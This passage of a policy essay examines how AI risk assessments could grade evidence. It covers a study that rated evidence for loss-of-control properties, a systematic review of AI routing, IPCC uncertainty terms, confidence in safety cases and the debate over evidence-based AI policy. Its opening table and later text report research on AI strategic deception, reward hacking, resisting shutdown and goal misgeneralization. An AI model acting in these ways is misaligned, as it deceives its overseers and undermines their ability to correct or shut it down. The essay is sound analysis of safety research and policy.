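| Goal misgeneralization: pursuing a wrong goal that happened to work in training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
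| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in how it is scored | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: knowing about itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
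| Strategic deception: creating false beliefs to achieve something | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

No study scored "reasonable" for external validity. Most of the deception experiments, for example, prompted the model to deceive someone or strongly guided it towards doing so, so they provide little evidence about whether it would deceive unprompted.

The raters directly contradicted each other in only two of 75 scores, where one chose "reasonable" and another "insufficient". But 78.7% of all their ratings were "proceed with caution", so random scoring in the same proportions would have made any two raters agree about 64% of the time. They actually agreed about 73% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. Uuk and colleagues also report a measure designed for lopsided ratings, which gave 0.67. Even if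 the raters agreed well, a scale does little to separate good studies from bad ones when almost four in five ratings are the same.

The labels are also easy to misread. "Weakly plausible" describes the evidence for loss of control, but many readers will take it to mean that loss of control is unlikely. "Speculative" can mean that the studies were badly flawed or that usable studies disagreed. Autonomous replication got this label because one study found that models could copy themselves, while another found that they fell short on the tasks involved. The first study did not test the whole process under realistic conditions, which is a good reason for caution. The second study's negative result is a weaker reason, because failure at one set of tasks does not disprove a genuine success at another.

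The rating for situational awareness conflicts with the International AI Safety Report, which says that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Uuk and colleagues stopped looking for studies in August 2025 and covered only systems available up to mid-2025, which they describe as a generation behind the latest ones. They also discounted a study that found models often recognized tests, because the models might have memorized public benchmarks. Readers who think this was too harsh can see exactly which score to challenge.

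All three raters list the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, among their affiliations. The results don't obviously favour the institute's position, since no property was rated highly plausible. But raters with different sympathies might have been stricter, and the team estimates that stricter raters would have called six of the eight properties speculative.

### Why the team did not search systematically

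Uuk and colleagues picked studies from existing surveys and online searches, favoring influential work. They argue that a keyword search would have worked badly because the field is small and fast-moving, and many of its preprints and company reports are not indexed under standard terms. They acknowledge that influential studies are more likely to report striking results. They also left out studies that did not explicitly discuss loss of control, so they could have missed relevant results from researchers with other interests.

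*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI research can be searched systematically on a much larger scale. It reviews studies of routing, in which an AI system decides what should handle each request, for example by sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. The researchers searched six databases, screened 13,884 records and included 2,289 studies. About two thirds of the studies from 2024 to 2026 were preprints. Language models helped with the screening and extracted the data, and the researchers checked a sample of 150 reports. The review is dated 25 November 2026, two months after the last date its search covered.

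Routing has more standard vocabulary than loss of control, yet Mai and colleagues could not rule out having missed studies that used different terms. Keyword searches alone would therefore probably fail for some AI risks. But a team could decide in advance which company websites, forums and databases to check, and publish a list of what it rejected and why.

### When almost everything is rated low

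Mai and colleagues built their own tool to assess whether each study compared methods fairly, reported costs as well as quality, and showed that the routing caused the improvement. They judged 38% of the studies that made comparisons to be at high risk of bias. Only a quarter of these studies reported repeated runs or a measure of chance variation for their main results. Of the studies that used pretrained language models, 95% did not address whether the models had already seen the test questions.

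The team then applied GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating to its eight main findings. It rated one finding moderate, three low and four very low. The moderate finding describes what designers do, as most systems pick particular components instead of blending the output of many. Every claim that one approach outperforms another was rated low or very low.

The grading rules may have partly determined this outcome. The methods section states that comparative claims started at low, but a note in the results says that ratings started at high. If comparative claims did start at low, none could have scored higher, because the team describes no reasons for raising a rating.

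The difference between "low" and "very low" was still somewhat useful. At one level of routing, methods that blend components were more often claimed to have better quality than the usual method. The team rated this finding low, and it held when they excluded studies at high risk of bias. They rated an apparent trade-off between better quality and lower computing costs very low. The correlation was −0.54 across all studies but only −0.13 among those with a named journal or conference. An engineer would be right to take the first finding more seriously, but would learn more from the reasons behind the ratings than from the labels.

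A government could learn from the first set of uniformly low ratings that performance claims in this field are often unreliable. Repeating "low" beside every claim in a long report would add very little. The report would be more useful if it named each claim's main weakness, such as "company's own test, never repeated" or "independent test of a discontinued model".

### Separating confidence from likelihood

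The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summarizes research for governments without recommending policies, so in this respect it is a closer precedent for AI assessments than WHO. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that a leading AI conference should build scientific consensus, and it draws lessons from the IPCC. IPCC authors try to reach agreement through discussion instead of voting. Where they can't, they use standard terms for uncertainty, and the reports can describe other interpretations and record dissent.

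The IPCC rates its findings on two scales. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on the evidence and on how much experts agree. Likelihood is a probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. The IPCC normally gives a likelihood only for findings in which it has high confidence.

Separate scales for confidence and likelihood would make it harder to mistake weak evidence for a small risk. An AI assessment could report low confidence in a claim about attackers and state that nobody can yet estimate its likelihood. Under the IPCC's practice, many claims about severe AI risks would have no likelihood rating, which would fairly reflect what is known.

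Defining terms doesn't ensure that people use them carefully. A 2010 review of the IPCC found that some authors had expressed high confidence in statements with little evidence behind them. David Budescu and colleagues found that readers took the likelihood terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped. The IPCC has also produced only six full assessments since 1988, a pace that would be too slow for AI.

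### How doubts add up in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in a safety case. They used a small part of an argument that a model could not help criminals much with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold.

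Being 95% confident in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 70%. In a full argument with 50 components, even 99.3% confidence in each would give only about 70% overall. These figures assume that doubts about different components are unrelated. Several separate arguments for the same conclusion could give higher confidence.

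Barrett and colleagues found such numbers hard to justify but thought producing them improved the safety case, because it forced people to look for doubts and decide which mattered most. They also tried a Delphi exercise with language models in place of human experts, which is easier to repeat than one with a human panel, but models trained on similar material could repeatedly make the same mistake.

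AI assessments could use the list of doubts without the numbers. A claim that AI will enable a biological attack depends on several steps, including getting materials, making the weapon and releasing it. Listing the evidence for each step would show officials where the argument is weakest and which study would help most.

### Forecasts and expiry dates

If an assessment included dated forecasts, later editions could report how accurate they were. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better: an 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over many forecasts, readers could see whether the experts tended to be too confident.

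This works for events that people can check within a few years, such as whether a model will pass a certain test, but it is little help with rare disasters. If one forecaster puts next year's risk at 0.2% and another puts it at 1%, their scores will be almost the same if the year passes without a disaster, as it probably will.

Expiry dates would deal with a different problem, the age of the evidence. The right date depends on the claim. If a model has broken into a secure network, that will always be true. A claim that models cannot do something should be reviewed whenever a more capable model appears, and a claim about how often a model misbehaves should lapse when the company changes the model. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar arrangement for safety cases, in which developers would update a numbered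 version after each round of testing and oversight bodies could consult the approved versions in a shared registry. They point out that companies that build products on someone else's model may not control when it changes.

Continuously updated reviews go further, because the reviewers keep searching for new studies and adding them. In Mai and colleagues' review, 81% of the studies were from 2025 or 2026, so a search that stopped at the end of 2024 would have missed them. But these reviews need a permanent paid team, so they make sense only for a few questions on which governments are likely to act.

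### What grading would gain and what it would cost

A common set of ratings would let a minister compare claims across chapters and reports. It would also help to locate disagreements, such as the one about situational awareness. Raters would have to judge a company's tests by the same criteria as everyone else's, so a famous laboratory would get no credit for its name. Peer review is not a reliable substitute for these ratings. Mai and colleagues found that studies in named journals or conferences reported better quality somewhat more often than preprints (78.8% against 73.5%), which may mean that publishers favour good results.

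The main practical objection to formal grading is the amount of work. The UN panel could not have done a systematic review of every subject in three months, but it could have graded perhaps ten claims that might change a government's decisions and left the rest ungraded.

A less demanding option is to check whether the evidence fits the claim. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research and policy, suggests asking what someone is claiming, what researchers tested, and whether the two match. Its example is a respected science benchmark that people often use to support inflated claims about AI reasoning. These questions cover much of what GRADE calls indirectness, and an editor could apply them to every important claim in a report, but they would not show whether the report's authors had overlooked a study.

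A four-level scale can also make ratings seem more precise and objective than they are. Uuk and colleagues' results depended heavily on how strict the raters were. Publishing each rater's scores, as Uuk and colleagues did, is a reasonable safeguard.

### Do demands for evidence favour inaction?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI leads governments to neglect some risks and can make evidence harder to get. Companies decide what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and others have never happened. The paper cites California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of powerful AI models. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, wrote that many people calling for evidence-based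 policy during that debate doubted that AI posed catastrophic risks, and that their calls implied governments should leave such risks alone until they knew more.

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it, such as registering models, reporting incidents and letting outsiders assess risks. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone the first kind, but consider it a reason to adopt the second, because those rules would produce better evidence. Of the 15 such measures they list, by their count the EU had at least partly adopted 14 as of February 2025, and the UK only one. They call the cost of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" next to the risks of AI, but they don't measure it.

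Casper and colleagues mainly criticize *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by 17 researchers including Bommasani. They complain that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. The criticism was fair, and a later version of the argument disclosed such ties, but the undisclosed ties do not show that the argument was wrong. The article asks for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, which leaves room for less demanding ones. Supporters of evidence-based policy also want governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and protect outside researchers. The two sides therefore agree on much of what governments should do now. They disagree more about whether governments should restrict AI before anyone has demonstrated serious harm, and rating the certainty of the evidence cannot settle that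 disagreement.

Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. The tobacco comparison is a poor argument against grading. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer so much that GRADE would have raised the rating of the observational studies, and an accurate grade in 1965 would have made the industry's doubts harder to defend. Climate change is a better example for them, because early warnings relied on predictions of damage that nobody had yet observed. GRADE would have correctly rated the evidence for those predictions as low, and opponents of action would have quoted that rating.

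Grading can also show when evidence of safety is weak. Casper and colleagues mention that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded on the tenth. A shuttle with a 28% chance of failing on each flight would survive nine flights about one time in 20, so nine successes were very weak evidence of safety. AI assessors should grade claims such as "the model does not help attackers" by the same rules as warnings, because grading only warnings would make companies' reassurances look stronger than they are.

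The effect of grading would depend largely on what officials think ratings are for. Bommasani describes GRADE as a way to determine which evidence is eligible for use in health policy. WHO does not use it that way, and its panels often act on evidence rated low or very low. If governments required a minimum grade before they would consider evidence, grading would have the effect that Casper and colleagues fear.

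Uuk and colleagues suggest that regulators should expect less evidence for some kinds of risk, because realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly. This is reasonable advice about when to act, but building it into the evidence rating would be a mistake, because a missing test leaves the same gap in knowledge whatever the reason it wasn't run.

### Which parts of WHO's reform could AI assessments use?

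WHO's reform had several parts, and a body that makes no recommendations doesn't have to adopt them all.

| Part of the reform | Could it transfer? | Form it might take |
|---|---|---|
| Stated questions | Yes | For each main claim, name the system, users, comparison, outcome and date |
| Search protocol | Partly | Full searches for a few claims; a published list of places checked for the rest |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Yes, with changes | Public declarations; nobody rates work by their own employer or funder |
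| Approving committee | Probably | Outside specialists in methods review the plan and the final draft |
| Rating scale | For some claims | Ratings for effects and frequencies, with reasons; other checks for demonstrations and forecasts |
| Evidence-to-decision step | No | Governments do this themselves |

Stating questions explicitly would take the least work and could prevent several of the UN panel's problems. If the panel had to specify a comparison, for example, it could not call deception "increasingly observed" without identifying an earlier period and citing evidence from both periods.

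A search protocol can't find tests that companies keep private. Assessors could ask every major developer for all its results on a question, including the disappointing ones, and publish the names of developers that refused. This would be less effective than checking a regulator's records, but readers would know whose results were missing.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave too few experts. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a large majority of the computer science professors examined had worked for big technology companies or received money from them. WHO excludes people with a financial interest from chairing its panels, and an AI assessment could apply the same rule to whoever leads the rating of a particular claim. Other experts with financial ties could explain the technology and correct errors without voting on the ratings. Declarations of interest should also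 cover campaigning organizations, whose staff may have strong views about the answer.

WHO's departments ignored its 2003 rules when nobody else checked their work, which is the main argument for requiring a committee's approval. AI assessments have no exact equivalent of WHO's departments, and a committee appointed by governments could weaken their independence if it had the power to block them. It would be safer to limit the committee to reviewing methods, choose most of its members from outside the project, and publish its objections alongside the report if the writers refuse to make changes. This would be weaker than the GRC's veto, but it would be embarrassing for the writers to publish a report with an attached objection that they had not searched properly for evidence.

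The rating scale deserves less priority than its prominence in GRADE suggests. Even a careful rating would mislead if the studies were badly chosen, and many claims about AI don't fit the scale. Assessors could first use it for randomized trials and other comparisons, where reviewers have decades of practice, and check whether officials understand the ratings before extending them to other evidence.

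The evidence-to-decision step belongs with governments because it involves costs, rights and how much risk people will accept. An assessment can still supply some of the facts, such as who would be harmed and whether the harm could be reversed. Some supporters of evidence-based policy propose "if-then" plans, in which governments agree in advance how to respond to particular evidence. For example, governments could agree to require outside testing if a trial found that AI at least doubled novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task. Assessors would then only need to report whether a trial had found this and how far to trust the result.
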